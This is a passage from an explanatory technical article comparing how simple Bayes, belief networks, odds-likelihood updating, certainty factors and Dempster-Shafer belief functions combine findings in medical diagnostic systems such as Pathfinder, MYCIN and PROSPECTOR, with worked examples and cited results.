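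The test used 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, so they were probably harder than average. A pathologist who had recently trained with him examined the slides and entered the features into both programs. Nathwani then saw the list of features and both sets of probabilities, in random order and without knowing which program had produced each set. He rated from 0 to 10 how well each set matched his own beliefs. Simple Bayes averaged 7.99 and the network 8.94. If the programs were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance only 0.7 per cent of the time (p = 0.007).

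Ratings do not measure how much the difference matters to a patient, so Heckerman and Nathwani also estimated the harm from wrong diagnoses. Their gold standard, the reference answer for each case, was the set of disease probabilities that Nathwani himself gave after reading the case's list of features. They did not use the patient's true disease because, in a separate study that did, a non-expert's mistakes in reading the slides had completely hidden the difference between the programs. Having an expert enter the features would not have solved this, because experts tend to recognise the disease at once and then report mostly the features that confirm it.

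He also stated, in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death), how bad it would be for a patient with each disease to receive each possible diagnosis. The researchers used each program's probabilities to choose the diagnosis with the least expected harm, and did the same with Nathwani's probabilities. A program's loss was how much more harm its diagnosis would be expected to cause than the one chosen from Nathwani's probabilities, judged by those same probabilities of his.

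| | Simple Bayes | Belief network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean expert rating | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Agreement with gold-standard diagnosis | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Mean loss in micromorts | 340 | 16 |
| Construction time | About 48 hours | About 85 hours |

The difference in loss looks much larger than the difference in ratings, but the evidence for it is weaker, with a significance level of 0.08, because it depends on a few cases. In the case-by-case results in Heckerman's book, three cases, with losses of 11,358, 3,269 and 3,269 micromorts, make up 99 per cent of the total for simple Bayes, and 47 cases had no loss.

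The two measures could also differ sharply for a single patient. In one case, Nathwani gave the simple-Bayes probabilities a 1 and the network's a 10, yet both programs led to the right diagnosis by his standard. In another, he gave the simple-Bayes probabilities an 8.5, but they led to one of the two losses of 3,269 micromorts.

Nathwani valued a micromort at $20, which makes the network worth about $6,000 more per patient than simple Bayes. The network took the two builders about 40 extra hours, and at their combined rate of $400 an hour, it would recover that cost after three patients. Without the costliest case, the advantage would still be about $2,200 per patient, enough to recover the cost after eight.

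Heckerman and Nathwani also conclude that the network diagnoses at least as well as its expert, because its loss of 16 micromorts did not differ significantly from zero. Fifty-three cases are too few to support this conclusion, since a few serious errors could easily fail to appear in them. The test also could not have shown the network doing better than Nathwani, because any departure from his judgement either counted as an error or did not affect the score.

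Most of the difference between the programs came from better probabilities rather than from the assumption of independence. Heckerman and Nathwani looked for causes in the 12 cases where the network's rating was more than 1.5 points higher. They found 17, since some cases had several. Thirteen were better probabilities, three were dependencies among findings that the pathologist had reported, and one was the division of a disease into subtypes.

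Some of the probabilities improved because the network split up the questions put to the expert, Nathwani. For the simple-Bayes version, he stated how often each disease shows a certain colour in the outer part of its large lymphoid cells. The colour depends on the type of cell, so he had to average over the types in his head. For the network, he stated how common each type is and what colour it tends to have, and the computer did the averaging. Other probabilities improved because similar diseases were grouped or because he had learned more since building the first version. For example, he had once said that clusters of a certain immune cell never occur in most of the diseases, but he then noticed a few during an earlier evaluation and watched for them in his daily work for a year.

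A simple-Bayes program could use most of these better numbers too, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm from wrongly assuming independence. However, simple Bayes had one advantage, because the builders had already tested and corrected that version on more than 300 imagined cases, compared with about 70 for the network.

### More than one disease

Pathfinder's network dropped the assumption that findings are independent, but it still assumed that each node contains only one disease. This is reasonable for lymph nodes but not for patients on a general hospital ward, who often have four or five diseases at once, according to Heckerman. If a patient in the running case had both d1 and d2, simple Bayes would still assign them probabilities of 0.594 and 0.356. A physician would read these numbers as doubt about which of the two is present. More evidence for d1 would lower the probability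 of d2, even though the patient had both.

A belief network can avoid this by giving each disease its own yes-or-no node. But n diseases that can all cause a finding have 2^n combinations, and the expert would have to state the probability of the finding for each. Heckerman's book describes an assumption, the noisy OR-gate, that reduces the number of probabilities to n + 1. Under this assumption, each disease has its own chance of producing the finding, whether or not the others are present, and the finding is absent only if no disease produces it and nothing else does. If d1 produces F1 with probability 0.8, d2 produces it with probability 0.4 and nothing else does, a patient with both diseases lacks F1 with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and shows it with probability 0.88. The calculation would be wrong if the diseases interacted, for example if treatment for one suppressed a symptom of the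 other.

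## Combining findings by multiplying odds

Odds-likelihood updating treats each diagnosis as a separate yes-or-no question, so d1 and d2 can both reach a high probability in a patient who has both. The method also suits rule-based programs. Each rule carries a likelihood ratio, and the program multiplies the odds by it when the finding is present, regardless of any other information about the patient. An expert can therefore add or change one rule without checking the others, a property Heckerman calls modularity in his 1985 paper on certainty factors. However, modularity conflicts with the laws of probability when there are three or more mutually exclusive and exhaustive diagnoses.

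### The formula for one diagnosis

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a diagnosis d after two findings, and it gives the probability of "not d" in the same way:

P(d | f1 and f2) = P(d) × P(f1 and f2 | d) / P(f1 and f2)

P(not d | f1 and f2) = P(not d) × P(f1 and f2 | not d) / P(f1 and f2).

Dividing the first line by the second removes the common denominator and leaves odds on both sides:

O(d | f1 and f2) = O(d) × P(f1 and f2 | d) / P(f1 and f2 | not d).

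This much is true whether or not the findings are independent. To split the fraction into one ratio per finding, the builder has to make two assumptions. The findings must be independent given d, which simple Bayes also assumes, and they must be independent given not d, which simple Bayes does not assume. For findings f1 to fn, the formula is then

O(d | f1, …, fn) = O(d) × λ1 × … × λn, where λk = P(fk | d) / P(fk | not d).

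Jaynes (1995), in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, gives an example from quality control in which both assumptions hold. Ten machines each make one defective widget in six, and an eleventh makes one in three. Each machine fills its own large box, and an inspector tests widgets from an unlabelled box. The odds that the box came from the eleventh machine start at 1 to 10. A defective widget is twice as likely from that machine, so it multiplies the odds by 2. A sound widget multiplies them by (2/3) / (5/6), or 0.8. After five defective and seven sound widgets, the odds are 0.1 × 2^5 × 0.8^7, or 0.67, which is a probability of 0.40.

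Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. According to Heckerman, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce noticed this in 1878 and called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence". A program can explain its reasoning by showing its user these weights, as the GLASGOW DYSPEPSIA system did.

### The running case

The expert's table contains P(f | d) but not P(f | not d). The program can calculate the second from the first:

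P(f | not d) = [P(f) − P(f | d) × P(d)] / [1 − P(d)].

The numerator is the proportion of all patients who have the finding but not d, and the denominator is the proportion without d. In Heckerman's comparison of the three methods, the denominator is printed as P(f), which is a misprint because the fraction would then equal P(not d | f). In the running case, 54 per cent of patients show F1 and 43 per cent show F2. The probability of F1 among patients without d1 is therefore (0.54 − 0.40) / 0.5 = 0.28, and its likelihood ratio for d1 is 0.8 / 0.28, or 2.857.

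| Diagnosis | Prior odds | λ for F1 | λ for F2 | Posterior odds | Probability | Rescaled | Simple Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1.000 | 2.857 | 0.536 | 1.531 | 0.605 | 0.621 | 0.594 |
| d2 | 0.429 | 0.667 | 1.680 | 0.480 | 0.324 | 0.333 | 0.356 |
| d3 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 1.212 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.050 |

The three probabilities sum to 0.974, although the patient must have exactly one of the diagnoses. The error arises with the second finding. After F1 alone, the probabilities would have summed to 1 and matched simple Bayes exactly, because applying a single ratio requires no independence assumption.

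Of the patients without d1, 60 per cent have d2 and 40 per cent have d3. Both findings are more common under d2 than under d3, so they tend to occur together in these patients. If the findings are independent given each diagnosis, 16.4 per cent of the patients without d1 show both. Odds-likelihood updating multiplies the findings' separate rates in this group, 0.28 and 0.56, and gets 15.7 per cent. It underestimates how often other diseases produce both findings, so it overestimates the probability of d1.

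The error for d2 is in the opposite direction, so its probability comes out too low. Patients without d2 have either d1, where F1 is common, or d3, where F2 is more common, so the two findings occur together less often in this group than if they were independent. The true figure for both is 18.6 per cent, but the product gives 21.4. The probability of d3 is too low for the same reason. These errors need not cancel, so the probabilities may not sum to 1. Rescaling corrects the sum but not the errors, and here it moves the probability of d1 further from the simple-Bayes figure.

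Findings can be dependent given not d even when neither causes the other. Jaynes warns against confusing physical independence with independence as evidence. For example, F1 may have no effect on F2 in any patient, yet a physician who sees F1 in a patient without d1 should suspect d2 more strongly and therefore consider F2 more likely.

The program could avoid the error by recalculating the ratios after each finding. Once F1 is known, 86 per cent of the probability outside d1 belongs to d2, and the ratio of F2 for d1 falls from 0.536 to 0.512. With that ratio, the posterior is 0.594, the same as under simple Bayes. But each rule's ratio would then depend on earlier findings, so the rules would no longer be modular.

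Changing the rival diagnoses can even reverse whether a finding counts for or against a diagnosis. A reader's comment on *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, a forum post, gives the example of a coin that may be fair, always land heads or always land tails. Seeing heads counts against a fair coin if the only serious alternative is the all-heads coin, but proves the coin fair if that alternative is the all-tails coin.

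### At most one useful finding per diagnosis

In the early 1980s, researchers disputed how restrictive the two assumptions are together. In 1981 Pednault, Zucker and Muresan claimed to prove that with three or more mutually exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses, the assumptions prevent any evidence from changing any probability. If they were right, PROSPECTOR could not update the probabilities of such hypotheses without violating its assumptions.

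In *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating*, Glymour (1985) showed that the claim was false. In medical terms, his counterexample has three equally common diagnoses. The first finding occurs in half of the patients with each diagnosis, and the second occurs in every patient with d1 and in nobody else. Both assumptions hold, yet the second finding shows that a patient has d1. Glymour traced the mistake to a theorem that Hussain published in 1972, whose derivation contained an algebraic error.

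The counterexample is unusual because one finding carries no information and the other rules out every diagnosis but one. Glymour did not know whether the claim would hold if every diagnosis had to keep a nonzero probability. Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, found that it would still be false, but proved that at most one finding can change the probability of any given diagnosis.

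The proof needs only short algebra. Suppose there are n diagnoses and two findings. Let hi be the prior of diagnosis di, and let pi and qi be the probabilities of the first and second findings given di. Let p and q be the probabilities of the two findings among all patients, and r the probability of both together. Independence given di means that patients who have di and show both findings make up hi pi qi of the population. Independence given not di then requires

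(r − hi pi qi)(1 − hi) = (p − hi pi)(q − hi qi).

Multiplying out and cancelling the term that appears on both sides gives

r(1 − hi) − hi pi qi = pq − hi p qi − hi q pi.

The next step adds up this equation over all n diagnoses. The priors sum to 1, and the sums of hi pi, hi qi and hi pi qi are p, q and r. The result is

(n − 2) r = (n − 2) pq.

If n is more than 2, then r = pq, so the two findings must also be independent among patients in general. Replacing r by pq in the second equation and dividing by hi leaves

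(p − pi)(q − qi) = 0.

One of the two brackets must be zero, so for each diagnosis, at least one of the two findings is exactly as common among patients with that diagnosis as among all patients, and its likelihood ratio is 1. With more than two findings, the same argument applies to every pair, so no diagnosis can have two findings that change its probability. If there are only two diagnoses, both sides of the third equation are zero and the restriction no longer applies.

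In the running case, the brackets for d1 are 0.54 − 0.8 and 0.43 − 0.3. Neither is zero, so no group of patients could match the expert's table and satisfy both assumptions.

Johnson also gave an example with four diagnoses in which both findings are useful. In whole numbers, it describes 24 patients, six with each diagnosis:

| | d1 | d2 | d3 | d4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both findings | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
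| First finding only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Second finding only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither finding | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Half of all patients show the first finding, as do half of those with d3 and half of those with d4, so the finding does not change the probability of d3 or d4. It lowers the probability of d1 from 1/4 to 1/6 and raises that of d2 to 1/3. Similarly, the second finding lowers the probability of d3 to 1/6 and raises that of d4 to 1/3, but does not change those of d1 and d2. For a patient with both findings, multiplying odds gives probabilities of 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 for d1 to d4, which sum to 1 and agree with the first row of the table.

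Real diagnostic findings do not divide up the diseases like this. Pathologists look at dozens of features because several of them bear on the same disease. Johnson considers independence given each hypothesis a reasonable approximation in many problems, but finds independence given that the hypothesis is false much less plausible. His example is a quantity measured with two instruments whose errors are independent. If we know the true value, one reading does not help us predict the other. If we know only that the true value is not 38, the readings are strongly related, because both will be close to whatever the value is.

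Duda, Hart and Nilsson had introduced the two assumptions for a single hypothesis and its negation, a case in which both assumptions can hold. Johnson says the mistake was extending them to more than two mutually exclusive hypotheses, and recommends keeping only the assumption of independence given each hypothesis, as simple Bayes does. Glymour mentions that Judea Pearl and Jin Kim had already argued for the same choice on practical grounds.

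The theorem shows that the assumptions contradict each other, but not how large the resulting errors are. In the running case, every rescaled probability is within 0.03 of its simple Bayes value, and the diagnoses rank in the same order. Experiments are needed to determine whether the errors matter in a working system, and Heckerman's Pathfinder comparison tested this.

### The washout effect

The errors can become large when many findings support the same hypothesis. Heckerman describes three equally probable hypotheses and a series of findings, each with a probability of 0.8 under the first hypothesis, 0.6 under the second and 0.2 under the third. Simple Bayes multiplies by these numbers for every finding, so the odds of the first hypothesis against the second grow by a factor of 4/3 each time, and the probability of the first approaches 1.

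In odds-likelihood updating, the ratio for the first hypothesis is 2 (0.8 divided by the average of 0.6 and 0.2), and the ratio for the second is 1.2 (0.6 divided by the average of 0.8 and 0.2). Both ratios are above 1, so both probabilities move towards 1. Rescaling then divides the total probability between them.

| Findings | Simple Bayes: first, second | Multiplied odds: first, second | After rescaling: first, second |
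|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.375 | 0.500, 0.375 | 0.500, 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.615, 0.346 | 0.667, 0.419 | 0.593, 0.372 |
| 4 | 0.757, 0.240 | 0.889, 0.509 | 0.634, 0.363 |
| 10 | 0.947, 0.053 | 0.998, 0.756 | 0.569, 0.431 |
| 20 | 0.997, 0.003 | 1.000, 0.950 | 0.513, 0.487 |

After four findings, the rescaled probability of the first hypothesis starts to fall, even though every new finding favours it over both of the others. A physician who kept ordering tests and getting the result that best fits the first disease would see the program give that disease a lower and lower probability.

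The ratio of 1.2 is correct for the first finding, when the second hypothesis has a stronger and a weaker rival of equal probability. The weaker rival soon becomes very improbable, leaving the first hypothesis as almost the only alternative to the second. The correct ratio is then close to 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, but the program continues to multiply by 1.2.

Heckerman calls this a tendency to "washout" differences, and he expects it in any domain where simple Bayes would produce a confident answer from a large body of evidence. Simple Bayes gave the more concentrated probabilities in all but one of the Pathfinder cases.

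Washout can also hide a different error, the double counting of evidence. In the running case, reporting F2 twice under two names led simple Bayes to put d2 ahead of d1, with 0.513 against 0.428. Odds-likelihood updating also counts the repeated finding twice, but after rescaling it gives d1 0.474 and d2 0.470. This correctly keeps d1 first, since the second report added no evidence. Heckerman suspects that subtle dependencies among features also remained in Pathfinder and that washout partly made up for the resulting double counting.

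This is not a good reason to prefer odds-likelihood updating. If the second report had been a new, independent finding with the same likelihoods as F2, simple Bayes would have correctly moved d2 into first place, and odds-likelihood updating would have wrongly left it second. The strength of the washout depends on the priors and likelihoods of the competing diagnoses, not on how much evidence the program has counted twice.

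### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

Heckerman's redefined certainty factor is another way of writing a likelihood ratio. In its simplest version, it is

CF = (λ − 1) / (λ + 1).

A ratio of 1 gives a factor of 0, a ratio of 3 gives 0.5, and a ratio of one third gives −0.5. As the ratio grows without limit, the factor approaches 1.

To combine two factors x and y, the program can turn them back into ratios, (1 + x) / (1 − x) and (1 + y) / (1 − y), multiply these, and turn the product into a factor again. The algebra simplifies to

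CF = (x + y) / (1 + xy).

For d1 in the running case, F1 has a factor of 0.481 and F2 a factor of −0.302. The rule combines them into 0.210. Multiplying the two findings' ratios, 2.857 and 0.536, gives 1.531, which also corresponds to a factor of 0.210.

MYCIN itself used a different rule, combining two positive certainty factors as x + y − xy and factors of opposite sign as (x + y) / (1 − m), where m is the smaller of their absolute values. Heckerman found the results close to those of his own rule over most of the range. The largest gap arises when a nearly conclusive finding in favour is combined with an even stronger one against, where MYCIN's result can approach −1/2 while his approaches −1/3.

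MYCIN's rule is also multiplication of likelihood ratios, with another conversion. If a likelihood ratio λ is converted to a certainty factor of 1 − 1/λ when it is above 1 and λ − 1 when it is below 1, multiplying the ratios gives exactly the same results as MYCIN's rule. For d1, the two factors are then 0.65 and −0.464. MYCIN's rule combines them into 0.347, which is also the factor for the product of the two ratios, 1 − 1/1.531. Heckerman proved that every definition of a certainty factor that meets a short list of requirements, such as giving the same result whatever order the evidence is combined in, is a conversion of the likelihood ratio. *Artificial Intelligence Dialects of the Bayesian Belief Revision Language* (Schocken and Kleindorfer, 1989) cites a similar result by Eric Horvitz and colleagues, who started from general conditions on how evidence should change belief.

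Certainty factors therefore rest on the same two independence assumptions and have the same restriction. Heckerman concluded that they cannot properly handle a set of more than two mutually exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses. MYCIN still used them on such sets and rescaled the factors to sum to 1, much as Heckerman later rescaled Pathfinder's probabilities.

MYCIN's method left out priors, while PROSPECTOR's required them. Grosof (2013; first presented in 1985) points out in *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability* that a prior behaves like one more finding. Prior odds of 0.25 have the same effect as starting at even odds and then receiving evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.25. A program that leaves out the prior therefore assumes even odds. This may be harmless for one yes-or-no question, but three mutually exclusive diagnoses would each start at a probability of 0.5, giving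 a total of 1.5 when the total cannot exceed 1.

Grosof also proved that Dempster's rule reduces to the same multiplication when each piece of evidence divides all of its mass between d and not d.

### When multiplying odds is sound

The method is exact for a single yes-or-no hypothesis if the findings are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Jaynes's box of widgets meets this condition because the only alternative to the bad machine is a machine that makes one defective widget in six. "Not cirrhosis" covers good health and every other disease, so findings may not be independent among patients without cirrhosis, even though the question has only two possible answers.

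Jaynes shows that this doubling can fail when there is a third possibility, even one with a prior of only one in a million. In his example, the third possibility is that the machine is broken and 99 per cent of the widgets in the box are defective. Suppose every widget the inspector tests is defective. At first, each one doubles the odds of the one-in-three machine, as before, and after seven those odds are about 10 to 1. The eighth lowers them, because the broken machine is now probable enough to affect the result. After eleven, the broken machine is the most probable explanation, and the odds of the one-in-three machine have fallen to about 0.6. A program that kept doubling would have put them at 205 to 1.

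In *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*, Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues (2013; first presented in 1986) measured how accurate PROSPECTOR's arithmetic was for a single conclusion with two pieces of evidence. They generated 800 small problems with known probabilities by computer and kept 139 sensible ones. They excluded, for example, problems in which one finding supported the conclusion but both together counted against it. PROSPECTOR's error in those excluded problems was often above 0.5. They varied how sure the user was of each finding in each remaining problem, which made 3,475 test cases.

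PROSPECTOR could also combine findings by "and" and "or" rules, but multiplying odds was the most accurate choice in 119 of the 139 problems. With the best rule for each problem, the average error was 0.014 when the findings were independent in the population and 0.022 when they were not. The largest error in each problem averaged 0.055 and 0.083, respectively. Findings that were independent in the population were not necessarily independent given the conclusion, so multiplying odds was not guaranteed to be exact even for them.

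The errors grew as the evidence became more informative, which is a problem for a diagnostic program. Yadrick and colleagues give an example designed to resemble parts of PROSPECTOR's real mineral models. The conclusion has a prior of 0.05. The first finding raises it to 0.60, the second to 0.70, and both together to 0.95. If the user is certain of both, multiplying odds gives 0.985, which is close to the correct 0.95. If the user thinks each finding has an even chance of being present, PROSPECTOR raises the probability part of the way for each finding separately and then multiplies the resulting ratios, which gives 0.84. The correct answer is 0.57, because there is one chance in four that neither finding is present, and the conclusion is then very unlikely.

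A builder with a long list of diagnoses can still multiply odds safely by comparing the diagnoses two at a time. Jaynes suggests choosing one hypothesis as a standard and calculating the odds of each other hypothesis against it. In the running case, F1 doubles the odds of d1 against d2 and F2 halves them, so they stay at 5 to 3. The odds of d1 against d3 start at 5 to 2, and the two findings multiply them by 8 and 0.6, which gives 12 to 1. If d1 has a weight of 1, d2 has a weight of 3/5 and d3 a weight of 1/12. Dividing each weight by the total gives 0.594, 0.356 and 0.050, the simple-Bayes probabilities.

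These ratios never involve a negation, so the second independence assumption is unnecessary. They also stay the same when the priors change, and each finding keeps a fixed ratio for each pair of diagnoses. However, the program can no longer treat each diagnosis by itself, because to give d1 a probability it needs the odds for every other diagnosis on the list.

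## Combining findings with belief functions

Belief functions require more computation than the other two methods because they work with sets of diagnoses. The Pathfinder group simplified the computation so much that their version could not account for evidence against a disease.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

A belief function starts from a *frame*, the set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive answers to a question. Shafer calls it the frame of discernment, and it is usually written Θ. In the jaundice example, Θ contains hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. A mass function m gives every subset of Θ a number from 0 to 1. These numbers sum to 1, and the empty set gets 0 because one of the answers must be true. The mass m(A) is the share of belief that the evidence commits to A without dividing it among A's members.

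Two other quantities follow from the masses:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that lie inside A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that have at least one member in common with A.

Bel(A) is the *belief* in A, the total mass that implies A. Pl(A) is the *plausibility* of A, the total mass that is compatible with A. Plausibility equals 1 − Bel(not A), so a diagnosis is less plausible the more the evidence supports its rivals.

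The liver test, for example, puts a mass of 0.6 on "hepatitis or cirrhosis" and 0.4 on the full list. The pair has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1. Hepatitis alone has a belief of 0, since no mass is on hepatitis by itself, and a plausibility of 1. Gallstones have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4.

The 0.4 assigned to the full list is not evidence against liver disease. Gordon and Shortliffe contrast this with a probability of 0.6 for the pair, which would require a probability of 0.4 for gallstones or cancer. If all the mass lies on single diagnoses, belief and plausibility are equal and the mass function is an ordinary probability distribution.

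### Dempster's rule step by step

Dempster's rule combines two mass functions on the same frame. It multiplies every mass in one by every mass in the other and gives each product to the intersection of the two sets, which contains the diagnoses they have in common. For a non-empty set A, the formula is

m(A) = [sum of m1(B) × m2(C) over all B and C whose intersection is A] / (1 − K),

where K, the conflict, is the sum of the products for which B and C have no diagnosis in common.

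Gordon and Shortliffe apply the rule to one patient with jaundice. The liver test gives the masses above. Another observation is evidence against hepatitis to degree 0.7, so it assigns a mass of 0.7 to "cirrhosis, gallstones or cancer" and the remaining 0.3 to the full list.

| | Cirrhosis, gallstones or cancer (0.7) | Full list (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis or cirrhosis (0.6) | Cirrhosis: 0.42 | Hepatitis or cirrhosis: 0.18 |
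| Full list (0.4) | Cirrhosis, gallstones or cancer: 0.28 | Full list: 0.12 |

Cirrhosis is the only disease in both supported sets, so it gets a mass of 0.42, even though neither observation supports only cirrhosis. Every pair of sets in the table overlaps, so K is 0 and the masses need no rescaling.

A third observation then supports hepatitis to degree 0.8 and leaves 0.2 on the full list. This contradicts part of the earlier evidence.

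| Earlier set and mass | Product with hepatitis (0.8) | Product with full list (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis, 0.42 | Empty set: 0.336 | Cirrhosis: 0.084 |
| Hepatitis or cirrhosis, 0.18 | Hepatitis: 0.144 | Hepatitis or cirrhosis: 0.036 |
| Cirrhosis, gallstones or cancer, 0.28 | Empty set: 0.224 | Cirrhosis, gallstones or cancer: 0.056 |
| Full list, 0.12 | Hepatitis: 0.096 | Full list: 0.024 |

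The conflict K is 0.336 + 0.224 = 0.56. The rule discards this mass and divides the other products by 0.44 so that they sum to 1 again. Hepatitis gets (0.144 + 0.096) / 0.44 = 0.545. Cirrhosis gets 0.191, "hepatitis or cirrhosis" 0.082, "cirrhosis, gallstones or cancer" 0.127, and the full list 0.055.

| Diagnosis | Belief before | Plausibility before | Belief after | Plausibility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
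| Hepatitis | 0 | 0.300 | 0.545 | 0.682 |
| Cirrhosis | 0.420 | 1 | 0.191 | 0.455 |
| Gallstones | 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.182 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.182 |

The evidence for hepatitis lowered the belief in cirrhosis from 0.42 to 0.191. Gordon and Shortliffe point out that MYCIN's combining rule lacked this effect because it updated each hypothesis without regard to competing hypotheses. As with simple Bayes, the order of the observations does not affect the result.

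Rescaling is the controversial part of the rule. The rule is undefined when K is 1, and Lotfi Zadeh's well-known objection concerns cases where K is close to 1. *Reasoning with random sets* (2024), a survey, describes two alternatives. Philippe Smets left the conflicting mass on the empty set, where the user can see how much the evidence disagrees. The disjunctive rule replaces intersections with unions, which makes sense if at least one of two sources is right but nobody knows which. This rule is very cautious. With the first two observations about the jaundice patient, it puts all the mass on the full list of diseases, because "hepatitis or cirrhosis" and "cirrhosis, gallstones or cancer" together cover all four.

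### What independence means for Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule multiplies masses, so it needs an independence assumption, but a different one from that of simple Bayes. *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (Smets, 2013; first presented in 1999) summarises the theory of hints, which Kohlas and Monney developed from Dempster's original work and which gives masses a fairly concrete meaning. In this theory, a piece of evidence has several possible interpretations, each with a known probability, and each interpretation places the true answer in a certain set. The belief in a hypothesis is the total probability of the interpretations that imply it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl used a similar model in his criticism of belief functions and described it in terms of "probabilities of provability" (Pearl, 1990).

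Under this reading, the liver test has a 60 per cent chance of being reliable, in which case the problem is inside the liver, and a 40 per cent chance of being uninformative. Dempster's rule assumes that the reliability of this test is independent of the reliability of the next one. It then excludes the combinations in which both tests are reliable but contradict each other.

Simple Bayes assumes that findings are independent among patients with the same disease, so a builder with enough case records could check the assumption by counting. The independence assumption in Dempster's rule is harder to check this way, because a mass of 0.6 often isn't based on a group of patients. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* notes that Dempster started from the usual statistical concept of independence and stressed how vague its meaning was in practice. Shafer then defined belief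 functions without an underlying probability space, which made the assumption even more problematic. In 1992, Smets tried to fill the gap by defining "distinct" evidence.

Counting the same evidence more than once is as harmful with belief functions as with the other methods. If the physician enters the liver test twice under different names, the belief in "hepatitis or cirrhosis" rises from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. After five entries it is 0.99.

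### The naive Dempster-Shafer method

Heckerman calls Pathfinder's version of the theory the naive Dempster-Shafer method. He and his colleagues knew little about uncertain reasoning when they designed it, and he published the details partly to warn other beginners.

The method gives each disease d its own two-element frame, {d, not d}. For each finding f, it puts a mass on d equal to the posterior P(d | f), which is the evoking strength the team calculated from Nathwani's frequencies. The rest of the mass stays on the whole frame, and none goes to "not d".

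Dempster's rule is then very simple. When two findings are combined, the only product that stays on the whole frame is the one formed from their two uncommitted masses, and everything else goes to d. For any number of findings, this gives a formula that Heckerman credits to Jeffrey Barnett:

Bel(d) = 1 − [1 − P(d | f1)] × … × [1 − P(d | fn)].

In the running case, the calculation is as follows.

| Diagnosis | Mass from F1 | Mass from F2 | Belief | Rescaled | Simple Bayes |
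|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.741 | 0.349 | 0.831 | 0.507 | 0.594 |
| d2 | 0.222 | 0.419 | 0.548 | 0.334 | 0.356 |
| d3 | 0.037 | 0.233 | 0.261 | 0.159 | 0.050 |

The beliefs sum to 1.640. Beliefs in mutually exclusive diagnoses cannot sum to more than 1 on a single frame, but these come from three unconnected frames. Heckerman rescaled the results for his experiment so that Nathwani would not immediately recognise that they were not probabilities.

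The ranking agrees with simple Bayes in this small case, but d3 gets about three times as much support as it should. F1 is strong evidence against d3 and lowers its probability from 0.2 to 0.037. The naive method treats this 0.037 as weak evidence for d3, so adding F1 to F2 raises the belief in d3 from 0.233 to 0.261.

No finding can lower a belief under this formula, because each new factor is at most 1. Suppose the patient also has a third finding that never occurs with d1 and occurs in half of the patients with d2 and half of those with d3. Simple Bayes now gives d1 a probability of 0, d2 0.878 and d3 0.122. The naive method gives the finding a mass of 0 for d1, which leaves the belief in d1 at 0.831, while the beliefs in d2 and d3 rise to 0.819 and 0.557. The naive method therefore still ranks d1 first, although the patient cannot have it.

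The method also counts the priors again with every finding. Suppose the third finding is instead equally common under all three diagnoses, so it carries no information. Its posterior for each diagnosis is the prior, and the method adds masses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The beliefs rise to 0.916, 0.683 and 0.409, which rescale to 0.456, 0.340 and 0.204. The probability of d1 should not have changed, but its share has fallen by 0.05. Ten such uninformative findings alone would produce beliefs of 0.999, 0.972 and 0.893.

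Heckerman identified both faults and suspected that the missing evidence against diseases did more damage than the repeated priors. Correcting the faults one at a time in the running case separates their effects. If the program puts the same posteriors on a single frame of three diagnoses, each finding's masses sum to 1, and support for one diagnosis counts against the others. Dempster's rule then gives 0.718 for d1, 0.258 for d2 and 0.024 for d3. These values reflect the evidence against d3, but they include the priors twice and so favour the most common diagnosis too strongly. Dividing each value by the diagnosis's prior and rescaling gives 0.594, 0.356 and 0.050, the simple-Bayes answer.

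### When Dempster's rule multiplies odds

A two-element frame is not a mistake in itself. With no mass left uncommitted, Dempster's rule on this frame multiplies odds, as Grosof proved. Suppose two pieces of evidence put masses of a and b on d and the rest on "not d". The only products that avoid the empty set are a × b, which goes to d, and (1 − a)(1 − b), which goes to "not d". After rescaling, the mass on d is

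ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)].

In odds form, this is a / (1 − a) multiplied by b / (1 − b). If each mass is computed from a likelihood ratio λ as λ / (1 + λ), its odds are λ, and Dempster's rule multiplies the likelihood ratios, as PROSPECTOR did.

For d2 in the running case, F1 has a ratio of 0.667, which gives a mass of 0.4, and F2 has a ratio of 1.680, which gives a mass of 0.627. The prior of 0.3 acts as a third piece of evidence. Dempster's rule combines the three into 0.324, the same value that odds-likelihood updating gave before rescaling.

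A piece of evidence with a mass of 0.5 on each side changes nothing in Grosof's case. A vacuous belief function, which leaves all its mass on the frame, changes nothing either.

The equivalence also helps explain the naive method's error. If a finding puts mass m on d and leaves the rest uncommitted, combining it with a prior probability for d multiplies the odds of d by 1 / (1 − m). F1's mass of 0.741 for d1 therefore acts as a likelihood ratio of 3.9, but the correct ratio is 2.9. Its mass of 0.037 for d3 acts as a ratio of 1.04, but the correct ratio is 0.15.

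The naive method would have given the same probabilities as odds-likelihood updating if the team had entered the prior only once and chosen the correct masses. For a finding with likelihood ratio λ, the correct mass is 1 − 1/λ on d when λ is above 1, and 1 − λ on "not d" when λ is below 1. The same conversions turn MYCIN's rule into multiplication of likelihood ratios.

Johnson's theorem would also have applied to it, since it would have relied on the same two independence assumptions. Avoiding that problem requires a single frame that contains all the diagnoses.

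### Smets's generalized Bayesian theorem

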